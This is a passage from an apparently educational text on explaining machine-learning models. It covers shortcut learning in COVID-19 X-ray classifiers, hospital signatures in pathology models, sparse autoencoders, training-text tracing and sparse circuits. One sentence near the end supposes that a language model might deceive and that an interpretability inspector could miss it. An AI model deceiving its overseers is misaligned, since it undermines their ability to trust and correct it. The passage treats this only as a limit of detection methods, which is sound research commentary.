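DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays by hand to isolate single features. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image raised the model's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million, and lowered them for the positive image by 5.63, dividing the odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by their p-values, none of these had a larger effect on the positive image and only four did on the negative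 one. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the positive collection, raised the log odds by 6.57.

These figures come from individual images, so they prove that a letter can determine a prediction but don't measure how often this happens. They confirm what the saliency maps had only suggested. As with the asthma term in the pneumonia model, the explanation was useful only because someone knew that the feature made no medical sense.

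### A review that found no clinically usable model

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed papers from January to early October 2020 that introduced models for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212 papers, kept 415 after screening titles and abstracts, and kept 319 of those after reading the full texts. Only 61 passed a quality check, and they judged that none of the models in those papers had potential clinical use.

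The reviewers assessed the papers rather than running the models, so some of the models may have worked, but the published evidence was too weak to tell. Of the 215 deep learning papers that failed the quality check, 132 didn't explain well enough how the final model was chosen.

Roberts and colleagues rated 45 of the 61 remaining papers at high risk of bias because of how patients were selected. Some papers used children as the uninfected group, so a model could score well by distinguishing children from adults. Others used public collections to which anyone could submit an image, with no way to confirm that the patient had COVID-19. Of the 61 papers, 47 tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data.

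Thirteen papers reported a test on data from elsewhere. In one of them, the researchers had not noticed that their "external" dataset was a compilation containing both of the datasets they had used for training.

Copies of training images in an external test set can greatly inflate a model's score. For example, suppose a model has memorised its training images and classifies all of them correctly, but is right on only 70% of new ones. If 60% of the external images are copies of training images, its measured accuracy is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 70% = 88%. The test then overstates how well the model works at other hospitals, because it has already memorised most of the test images. Such copies can be hard to find, because a program that looks for identical files will miss an X-ray that someone has cropped or saved in another format.

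Journals and preprint sites published many of these models, but hospitals seem to have made little use of them. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests and hospitals feared liability. At least one of the criticised models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though it is unclear whether they used it for care or only for research. If DeGrave is right, hospitals mostly avoided unwarranted acceptance, but for reasons that had little to do with the models' explanations.

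### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

The COVID-19 collections were small and hastily assembled. Pathology, the study of tissue under the microscope, has larger and older collections from many more hospitals, so researchers can use them to check whether more varied data removes the problem.

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive, is one of the best-known collections. *Biased data, biased AI* examined 8,579 of its slides, which came from more than 140 institutions and were all stained with the same standard pair of dyes. The study passed the slides through two networks of the same design and tried to identify each slide's institution from the features the networks extracted. Features from the network trained only on non-medical images identified the institution with 70% accuracy, while features from the network trained to recognise cancer types in TCGA did so with more than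 86% accuracy.

Part of that accuracy may come from medical differences between institutions. If an institution contributed mainly kidney cancers, for example, recognising kidney tissue would narrow down the source. But a network trained only on everyday photographs is unlikely to have specialised in telling cancers apart, and its features were still usually enough to identify the institution. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) calls such traces site-specific signatures and treats them as a source of bias as well as a threat to accuracy.

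An institution's signature does harm only when the institution also predicts the label, because only then does a model gain from using it. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of one institution sending mostly malignant cases and another mostly benign ones. With 140 institutions, few people would check the balance of labels for each one, so a large collection can contain many small shortcuts instead of one obvious one.

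### Measuring robustness in pathology foundation models

Pathology foundation models are neural networks trained on huge numbers of tissue images, mostly without labels. They turn each image into a long list of numbers called an embedding. A hospital can train a small classifier on these embeddings for its own task, such as recognising a cancer type. If the embeddings contain hospital signatures, every classifier trained on them can learn the same shortcuts.

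De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public models. They introduced a robustness index that looks at each image's nearest neighbours, meaning the images with the most similar embeddings. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) gives a formula for the index, which amounts to

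$$RI_k=\frac{B_1+B_2+\dots+B_n}{M_1+M_2+\dots+M_n}$$

Each B is the number of an image's k nearest neighbours that share its biological class, each M is the number that come from its medical centre, and n is the number of images. The skin cancer study used k = 25. If, on average, 15 of an image's 25 neighbours show the same kind of tissue and 20 come from the same hospital, the index is 15/20, or 0.75.

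Only one of de Jong and colleagues' ten models, Virchow2, scored above 1. For all but one model, a classifier could identify the hospital from the embeddings with 93–99% accuracy, according to a summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). Hospital origin was easier to predict than the tissue's source in the body or the type of cancer. When the classifiers made mistakes, they tended to confuse an image with images of other cancer types from the same hospital, which is strong evidence that the hospital signatures affected predictions.

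An index of 1 has no fixed meaning, though, because the index depends on the number of classes and hospitals. Suppose a dataset has two equally common classes spread evenly over five equally large hospitals. If the embeddings are noise, on average half of an image's neighbours share its class and a fifth share its hospital, so the index is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Perfect embeddings have an index of 1/0.2 = 5, and embeddings that group images only by hospital have an index of 0.5/1 = 0.5. The index can therefore be used to compare models on the same dataset, but values from different datasets aren't comparable.

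A later benchmark, PathoROB, uses a version of the index on which full robustness is 1. It combines three datasets with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that Kömen and colleagues evaluated 20 models and found scores from 0.463 to 0.877. *A Distributional Robustness Margin* measured the robustness of 20 models in a different way and ranked them similarly on three benchmarks, with a correlation of about 0.90. The differences between models therefore seem to be real and not specific to one dataset.

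In Kömen and colleagues' comparison of 20 models, those trained on more data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.692. Because there were so few models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 0.36 to 0.87 by a standard approximation. The models trained on more data may also have had more varied data or other improvements, so the correlation doesn't show that the amount of data made them more robust.

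Larger models are a less promising route. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve pathology foundation models and older networks on images disturbed in eleven realistic ways in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*. The foundation models were more resilient than the older networks, but mid-sized foundation models were at least as resilient as the largest. Yajnik and colleagues recommend focusing on data quality instead of model size.

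Correcting the images or the embeddings after training helped only partly. Kömen and colleagues combined stain normalisation, which adjusts each slide's colours towards a common standard, with batch correction, which removes systematic differences between hospitals from the embeddings. Performance still dropped between medical centres.

Further training has worked better. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), it raised the PathoROB index of every model tested by 0.048 to 0.366. Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of matching images together and pushes those of other images apart. Here the aim is to give the same tissue nearly the same embedding whatever the stain or scanner. The scores tended to converge near 0.9, so the weakest models gained the most.

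After fine-tuning, the share of neighbours with the same biological class fell for every model on the TCGA part of the benchmark, though the study describes such changes as small compared with the gains in robustness. The fine-tuning may also have removed some real information about the tissue. Even after fine-tuning, the scores remained below 1.

### Two accurate networks, one of which relied on noise

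A network's training before it sees the medical images also affects how much it relies on shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues used networks first trained on everyday photographs, as was common. Haynes found that starting this way and then training on a small COVID-19 dataset encouraged shortcuts. Networks first trained on other chest X-rays lost significantly less performance on new datasets and, in a test that covered parts of the image, depended less on regions outside the lungs.

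Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* describes a materials science study from October 2026 that found a similar contrast. Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University used X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters a beam into a pattern, to estimate how much of a titanium alloy was in each of two crystal forms, alpha and beta. The physically meaningful part of the pattern is its Bragg reflections, the peaks whose positions depend on the spacing of the atoms.

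Mehdi and colleagues compared two networks, one trained on ImageNet photographs and the other on the same photographs and then on simulated diffraction patterns. They fine-tuned each on only 250 real patterns, and both were highly accurate in conventional tests. Robustness tests and attention maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the output, then showed that the first network relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the second relied on the Bragg reflections.

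Noise could predict the alloy's composition only if the two varied together in the real patterns. That might happen if a laboratory measured alpha-rich samples with a longer exposure. A simulation would not normally reproduce that correlation, which may be why the second network learned the peaks instead.

This is an example of the Rashomon effect with practical consequences. The explanations revealed a difference between the two networks that the accuracy scores could not, and the robustness tests independently supported this finding. The comparison covers only two networks and one alloy, so it can't show how often simulated training data prevents such shortcuts.

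### Fixing the data, the test and the images

DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*) that changing the network's design had little effect in their work, while better data had a large effect. They recommend that every institution in a study supply both positive and negative cases. If the proportion of positives is the same at every institution, a equals b in the formula for the source-only model, and the model's AUC drops to 0.5.

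Analysts can sometimes restore the balance after collection by giving images different weights. In the example with 400 positive and 100 negative images at hospital A and the reverse at hospital B, weighting each image in the two large groups by 0.625 and each in the two small ones by 2.5 makes every group count as 250 images. This reduces precision. By a standard approximation, the 1,000 weighted images are worth about as much as 640 equally weighted ones. Weighting cannot restore the balance if a hospital supplied no negative images. Methods that train a model to ignore the source fail in that case too, as DeGrave and colleagues point out, because ignoring the source would also mean ignoring the label.

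Even if every hospital contributes the same proportion of COVID-19 patients, images within a hospital can differ in ways that correlate with the diagnosis. A hospital might X-ray its COVID-19 patients with a portable machine on the ward and everyone else in the radiology department, so a model could predict the diagnosis from the type of machine. DeGrave and Janizek therefore suggest involving clinicians from the start, since clinicians know how their hospital takes its images.

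Analysts can also leave the data unchanged and test the model on hospitals excluded from its training. With five hospitals, an analyst trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each hospital has been tested. A signature that exists at only one hospital can't raise the score there, because the model has never trained on it. The separate results are more informative than their average. If the five AUCs were 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.62, the average of 0.83 would hide how poorly the model performed at the last hospital.

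This test can't be run on either of DeGrave and colleagues' datasets if each collection counts as one source, because holding out a collection removes all the positive or all the negative images from training. It also misses shortcuts that exist at every hospital, such as a patient's sex. A good score at a new hospital is therefore necessary but not sufficient, so even after a model passes, it is useful to edit images and check whether the prediction changes.

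Harmonising, or making images from different hospitals more alike, works best when the data are already balanced. A simple form of batch correction subtracts each hospital's average from every embedding. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for cancer and 0 for benign tissue, and the scanners have no effect on it. If 80% of hospital A's slides show cancer and 20% of hospital B's do, the correction gives:

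| Slide | Before | Hospital average | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, hospital A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Benign, hospital A | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Cancer, hospital B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Benign, hospital B | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

A cancer slide from hospital A and a benign slide from hospital B differed by 1 before the correction and differ by only 0.4 after it. The correction removed part of a real difference between the patients as if it were a difference between the hospitals. If A had sent only cancer slides and B only benign ones, every value would become 0 and the medical information would be lost. If both hospitals had the same proportion of cancers and B's scanner added a constant to every value, the correction would remove the constant and leave the medical difference intact.

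All of these remedies depend on knowing where each image came from. A useful record would include the hospital, scanner, date, beam direction, any processing, the original collection and the basis for the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues argue for routinely publishing such details so that experts can predict shortcuts. Such reporting was far from standard in 2020. Of the 37 deep learning papers that passed Roberts and colleagues' quality check, 26 did not even report the demographics of the patients in their training and test sets.

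Detailed records can conflict with privacy, since a hospital's name and an exact date may help identify a patient. Replacing hospital names with codes still lets analysts balance the labels and hold out whole hospitals. But if two collections use different codes for the same patient, users may unknowingly train on an X-ray from one and test on its copy from the other.

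## Explaining finished language models from their features and training text

DeGrave and colleagues could trace many of the X-ray models' errors back to four image collections. A language model learns from far more data and sources. It is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 32 billion parameters. According to *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), its training data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. If a token is three-quarters of a word, reading them all at 250 words a minute without a break would take about 26,000 years.

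Reading a finished language model's parameters doesn't help much in explaining its output. A single neuron, the simplest unit of the network, might respond to both legal citations and cake recipes, so it can't be given one meaning. In Lipton's terms, the model is neither simulatable nor decomposable. Researchers therefore rely on post-hoc explanations. Some methods translate the model's internal activity into concepts, and others search its training text for the source of an output.

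### How a sparse autoencoder works

For every token a language model processes, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. The list has 768 numbers in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 8,192 in Llama-3.1-70B. Many researchers believe that a layer represents far more concepts than there are numbers in the list. On this view, each concept corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern across the whole list, and only a few concepts are active at once. Researchers call these directions features. They differ from the features of a table, which are its input columns.

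A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that tries to find the directions:

1. Run a large amount of text through the finished model and record the activation x at one layer for each token. The language model itself doesn't change.
2. Turn x into a much longer list z with one strength per feature, using z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
3. Rebuild the activation as x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature.
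4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss, and repeat with more text.
5. Collect the passages that activate each feature most, and have a person or another language model write a label for it.

The standard loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second term adds up the strengths of all the features, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has features pointing along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation exactly as 3 of the first plus 4 of the second, or as 5 of the third alone. The penalty is 7λ for the first solution and 5λ for the second, so training favours the single feature. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each token.

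Neither version can separate all features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that without further assumptions, no autoencoder can reliably distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. The same problem arose in the additive pneumonia model with overlapping inputs such as asthma and wheezing.

### Same data, different features

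If an autoencoder finds the concepts a model uses, a second autoencoder trained on the same data should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, varying only the random starting weights.

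They then used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, to pair each feature in one autoencoder with a partner in the other. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of features met this standard. For a larger autoencoder, with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% did.

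Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one still had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label predicted its activity well, but the feature paired with it in the second autoencoder responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second autoencoder might never have learned of the first feature. Breiman's Rashomon effect appears here in an explanation instead of a predictive model.

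Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each autoencoder's features reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, which is not directly comparable with the 42% because the model was different and the matching rule was looser. About half of the features (52%) reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, while 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them.

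The unstable features mattered less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of features and measured the damage to the rebuilt activations and to the model's predictions. Deleting unstable features did much less damage than deleting stable ones, even though the researchers deleted four times as many to allow for how rarely they were active. The labels also differed, with "substring" appearing in 39% of those for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones.

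Together, the unstable features still covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, but each run divided it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders found the other 80 almost every time, while features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane, and nothing in the data favours one. This could explain the instability in real models, though the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

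### Choosing between a close fit and stable features

The autoencoder's design also affects how often its features recur. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same layer of GPT-2, and three of them appear below. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
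|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Variance explained measures how closely the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. The design with the closest fit had the least stable features, so there seems to be a trade-off between faithfulness and replicability. Gerasimov and colleagues largely avoided it by pooling the features of several autoencoders, keeping those most likely to recur, and briefly training a new autoencoder from them. The new autoencoder fitted nearly as well as an ordinary TopK one and had more stable features, but the method requires training several autoencoders first.

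In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to identify stable features with less computation. They calculated six statistics for each feature of a single autoencoder on Pythia-70M, such as how often the feature is active and how close its ten nearest neighbours are. A logistic regression on these statistics distinguished stable from unstable features with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for activity alone. The same regression reached 0.82 on Pythia-410M, close to the result of a regression fitted to that model. On GPT-2 it scored 0.41, worse than chance, but reached 0.77 after the researchers rescaled the statistics for that model.

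Some reports of stable features may be too optimistic because the autoencoders shared a starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the autoencoders in its Gemma Scope collection began from the same random seed, so matches between them don't show that independent runs would agree. *Aligned Training* (2026) similarly attributes the gains of archetypal autoencoders, which were designed to improve stability, to shared starting weights. Its own change to training raised agreement between seeds for both ReLU and TopK autoencoders.

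### Why the most important features recurred least

People who use autoencoders usually study the features whose deletion most worsens the model's predictions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined these features in ten models of up to 70 billion parameters. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

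The cause was a few enormous numbers that many language models produce in their activations. In the middle layers of the ten models, a single direction accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance. A TopK autoencoder can rebuild this direction in many ways. Suppose the activation is (10, 0). One feature along (1, 0) with a strength of 10 rebuilds it exactly. So do two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) with strengths of 8.33 each, because their second numbers cancel out. Both solutions are equally good under TopK as long as they stay within the limit of k features, so different runs learn different ones.

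Such features look important because deleting one of the pair in the example leaves (5, −6.67) or (5, 6.67), which gives the activation a large second number it did not have before. Delisle and Tan found that this loss of cancellation explained most of the damage in the four models they checked. The standard penalty would discourage the pair, since its strengths add up to 16.7 instead of 10. When Delisle and Tan added a small penalty of this kind to TopK on GPT-2, agreement on the top 50 features rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in fit.

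Their main remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised agreement on the top 50 features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Agreement across all features stayed between 44% and 68%, so the remedy mostly changes which features reach the top of the list. Better agreement didn't guarantee useful features. In a test of whether editing five features could switch a model's choice between "is" and "are", the success rate rose from 0% to 37.5% on Pythia-1.4B but only to 2% on Qwen-2.5-7B.

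The dominant direction had also inflated the usual measure of faithfulness, the share of variance explained. If one direction holds 99% of the variance, an autoencoder that rebuilds it perfectly but misses half of the remaining variance still explains 99.5% of the total. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of what lay outside the dominant direction. Accuracy was misleading in the same way for predicting civil wars, because peace was so common.

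### The autoencoder has training data of its own

An autoencoder learns from whatever text someone runs through the language model, so that text needs curation too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with others trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, even 5 million tokens were enough to preserve most of the model's predictions. But for one TopK variant, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched those learned from 500 million. The share rose to 17% with 25 million tokens and 29% with 50 million.

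These figures may overstate how well independent runs would agree. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same position number in both autoencoders. With thousands of features, that would be very unlikely unless the runs shared their starting weights.

The choice of text mattered as well as the amount. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples with samples chosen for maximum variety. The varied samples produced features with higher-scoring labels in 79% of comparisons, but the random samples generally preserved the model's predictions better. Choosing text for variety therefore involved a trade-off between comprehensibility and faithfulness, at least if the label scores measure comprehensibility.

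Text that is unfamiliar to the language model can make the features less stable. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained two autoencoders on text that Pythia-2.8B had generated, and the two shared 29% of their features. Two trained on a collection of instructions and answers shared 13%, and Pythia-2.8B had not been trained to follow instructions. However, self-generated text was no better than ordinary web text. On each of five other models, autoencoders shared more features when trained on at least one of two web collections than when trained on the model's own text.

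*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues that an autoencoder trained on broad text uses its limited number of features to represent the most common patterns. The paper's autoencoders trained on medical text found more specific medical features than general-purpose ones did. A hospital might reasonably prefer the medical autoencoders, but they would be a poor basis for listing everything the model has learned.

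Features also have to work on new data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question is answerable. The best features reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on the dataset used to select them, compared with 0.9 for a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. Only a few of the selected features did well on other datasets.

### Good labels for an untrained network

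People judge features mainly by their labels. A common test gives a language model a feature's label and some new passages, and asks it to pick out where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers, trained autoencoders on the resulting activity, and applied this test to the autoencoders' features.

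For the largest model, the label scores for the random and trained networks overlapped. The scores differed more for the smallest model. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token fed to the trained model with fresh random noise, and the scores dropped to near chance. The test can therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but it often can't distinguish a trained network from a random one.

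A random network still responds consistently to the same word, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active only on "often", and a label that describes it this way will be correct. Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers of the trained models were active on more varied words, while those in the random networks mostly stayed specific to one or a few. The average label score does not reflect this difference because simple features are easy to label.

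Retraining the autoencoders is a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though many features still had good labels. High stability is therefore evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned, although a stable feature could still have a misleading label.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed some of its weights at random values, or let each feature's direction move only a limited distance from a random start. These baselines scored 0.87 for labels and 0.73 for editing facts in the model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. This is somewhat weaker evidence against autoencoders than it seems, because one of the baselines still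 let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for learning.

Their test on artificial data is harder to dismiss. They generated activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. If real models behave similarly, an autoencoder could miss the kind of rare behaviour a safety inspector would look for, so failing to find a "deception" feature would be weak evidence that the model never deceives.

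### Finding an output's words in the training text

The other approach starts from a model's answer and looks for its source. OLMoTrace searches the complete training data of the OLMo models for exact matches. It works as follows:

1. Split the answer into tokens and find every longest stretch that appears word for word in the training data. A stretch can't continue past the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the most distinctive stretches. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in Liu and colleagues' test, that means 23 of them. Long stretches with rare words rank highest.
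3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch and merge any overlaps.
4. Rank the documents by how similar they are to the whole question and answer.

The search is fast because it uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. Each step can halve the remaining list, so searching 4.6 trillion positions takes about 42 steps. The system takes 4.46 seconds per answer on average. It runs on one machine without graphics processors but needs 40 terabytes of fast disk space.

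In one example, the model generated the statement that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data, and a user could open the documents and often the original web pages. The match doesn't prove that the statement is true or that the model learned it from those pages. Liu and colleagues warn against treating matches as causes of the output or as supporting evidence for it.

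Exact matching also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Every new name interrupts a match, so longer passages break into short fragments that occur in many programs. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did.

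### Estimating what would happen without a document

Influence functions address the question of cause more directly. They estimate how an output would change if a document had been absent from training, without retraining the model. Let L be the model's loss, which is low when it considers a text likely, and let n be the number of training documents. The estimate is

$$\Delta L(\text{output})\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(\text{output})^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(\text{document})$$

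The gradient ∇L(document) measures the direction and strength with which training on the document pushes each parameter. H is a matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises as the parameters move, which limits how far the document can shift them. The gradient ∇L(output) converts that shift into a change in the output's loss. A positive result means that the output would have been less likely without the document.

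The calculation is easy for a one-parameter model that learns the average of its data. For the values 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10, the average is 5. The value 10 has a gradient of 5 − 10 = −5 and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing it would change the average by −5/5 = −1. The true change is −1.25, because the remaining four values average 3.75. This error shrinks as the dataset grows. Language models add another source of error, because the formula assumes that training has reached an exact minimum of the loss, and developers usually stop before that.

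The method's computing requirements are the bigger obstacle. For a model with 32 billion parameters, H would have about 10²¹ entries, and the method also needs a gradient for each of 3.2 billion documents. Analysts can approximate H and score only a shortlist of documents, but they then miss any source that isn't on the shortlist. Liu and colleagues consider influence functions effective on a small scale but intractable for trillions of tokens.

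| Method | Main cost | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | An index of all the training text | These words were in the training data |
| Influence estimate | A gradient for every document considered, and an approximation of H | Removing this document would probably have made the output less likely |
| Retraining without the document | A full training run, ideally several | The output did become less likely without it |

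Even a perfect estimate of one document's influence could mislead. Suppose 1,000 web pages give the date the Space Needle was built. Each would have an influence near zero, because removing it alone would change almost nothing, but the model might be unable to give the date if all 1,000 were removed. De-duplicating the corpus makes influence estimates easier to interpret, but it leaves pages that state the same fact in different words.

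### Why tracing needs an open corpus

Someone with access to a model can train an autoencoder on it without its training data, but tracing the model's output to its training text requires that data. Many developers, including Llama's, keep their data secret, so outsiders can't trace what Llama writes. *Dolma* (2024) provides an open corpus of three trillion tokens. Its creators used it to train a small model, OLMo-1B, which performed about as well as other models of its size, so openness didn't clearly reduce accuracy, at least at that scale.

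The corpus also has to be complete and well documented. If a search finds no match, the model may have produced a new sentence, or its developer may have left part of the data out of the index. Leaving out even a small part can hide a match. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a calculation in a correct answer to a competition problem appeared word for word in the data from the final stage of training, which make up less than 0.1% of the tokens. Good records of where each document came from help users judge whether the source is reliable.

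Openness also has drawbacks. Liu and colleagues note that their tool makes it easier to find private information, copyrighted text and abuse in the training data. Removing such documents from the public index but not from the training data would only partly protect people's privacy, and would make it harder to interpret a search that finds no match.

### Are larger models harder to explain?

Several results suggest that autoencoders agree less on the features of larger language models. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement on Llama 3 8B than on smaller models, and Cho and colleagues report a steeper decline. With the same web corpus, two autoencoders shared 54% of their features on GPT-2, and 58%, 22% and 11% on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, respectively.

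These comparisons don't isolate the effect of model size. Larger models usually get autoencoders with more features, and Paulo and Belrose found that adding features lowers agreement even when the language model stays the same. Training length matters too. Cho and colleagues trained on only 100–150 million tokens, and in Lim and colleagues' experiment the share of stable features was still rising well beyond that point.

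Delisle and Tan used a more uniform design, with four autoencoder features for every number in the activation in all ten models. Agreement didn't fall steadily as model size increased. Before any correction, 38% of the top 50 features recurred on Llama-3.1-70B, compared with about 6% on the much smaller GPT-2 and 92% on Gemma-2-9B. The dominant direction in the activations predicted these differences better than the number of parameters did.

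Label scores improve as models grow, but Heap and colleagues saw the same improvement in random networks, so higher scores are weak evidence that people understand larger models better.

Size increases the amount of material to check. *Resurrecting the Salmon* cites an autoencoder with 34 million features that still had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs. Nobody could read the labels for that many features. Text search scales better, because doubling the corpus doubles the disk space but adds only one step to each search.

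## Language models built to be readable

Autoencoders and text search explain a language model after it has been trained. Two research teams have changed the training so that parts of the model are easier to read. Researchers at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to zero, which leaves each part of the network with only a few connections. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, trained a language model to make its predictions partly through 33,732 named concepts.

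### Training with most weights at zero

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and its layers take turns reading from the list and adding to it. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, each neuron has a connection to every number in the list. A concept can then spread over many neurons, while each neuron works on many concepts at once. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made this harder by removing most of the connections:

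1. Train a transformer to predict the next token in the usual way, adjusting all its weights a little at each step.
2. After each adjustment, keep only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. A weight at zero can return if a later adjustment makes it large enough.
3. Keep fewer and fewer weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains.

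The models learned only from Python code that larger language models had written. Of the 35 billion tokens, 10 billion were deliberately simple, repetitive code, meant to make clear patterns appear even in small models. Gao and colleagues didn't test how much this choice helped, so some of the models' readability may come from the simple data.

### A circuit for closing quotation marks

A circuit is the part of a network that performs one task. It is made up of nodes, each a single neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. They froze every node outside the circuit at its average value over the training text, so that it carried no information about the current input. The search removed nodes as long as the loss stayed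 at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. They then froze only the circuit and left the rest of the network running. Performance on the task collapsed, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The published circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works as follows:

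1. In an early layer, a "quote detector" neuron becomes positive on any opening quotation mark.
2. In the same layer, a "quote type" neuron becomes positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
3. Later, an attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type.
4. A positive result raises the probability of a double closing mark, and a negative result that of a single one.

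For the attention head, let q be a number at the current token, and let k and v be the detector and type values at each earlier token. The head's output is a weighted average of the types:

$$\text{output}=\sum_i w_i v_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{q k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q k_j}}$$

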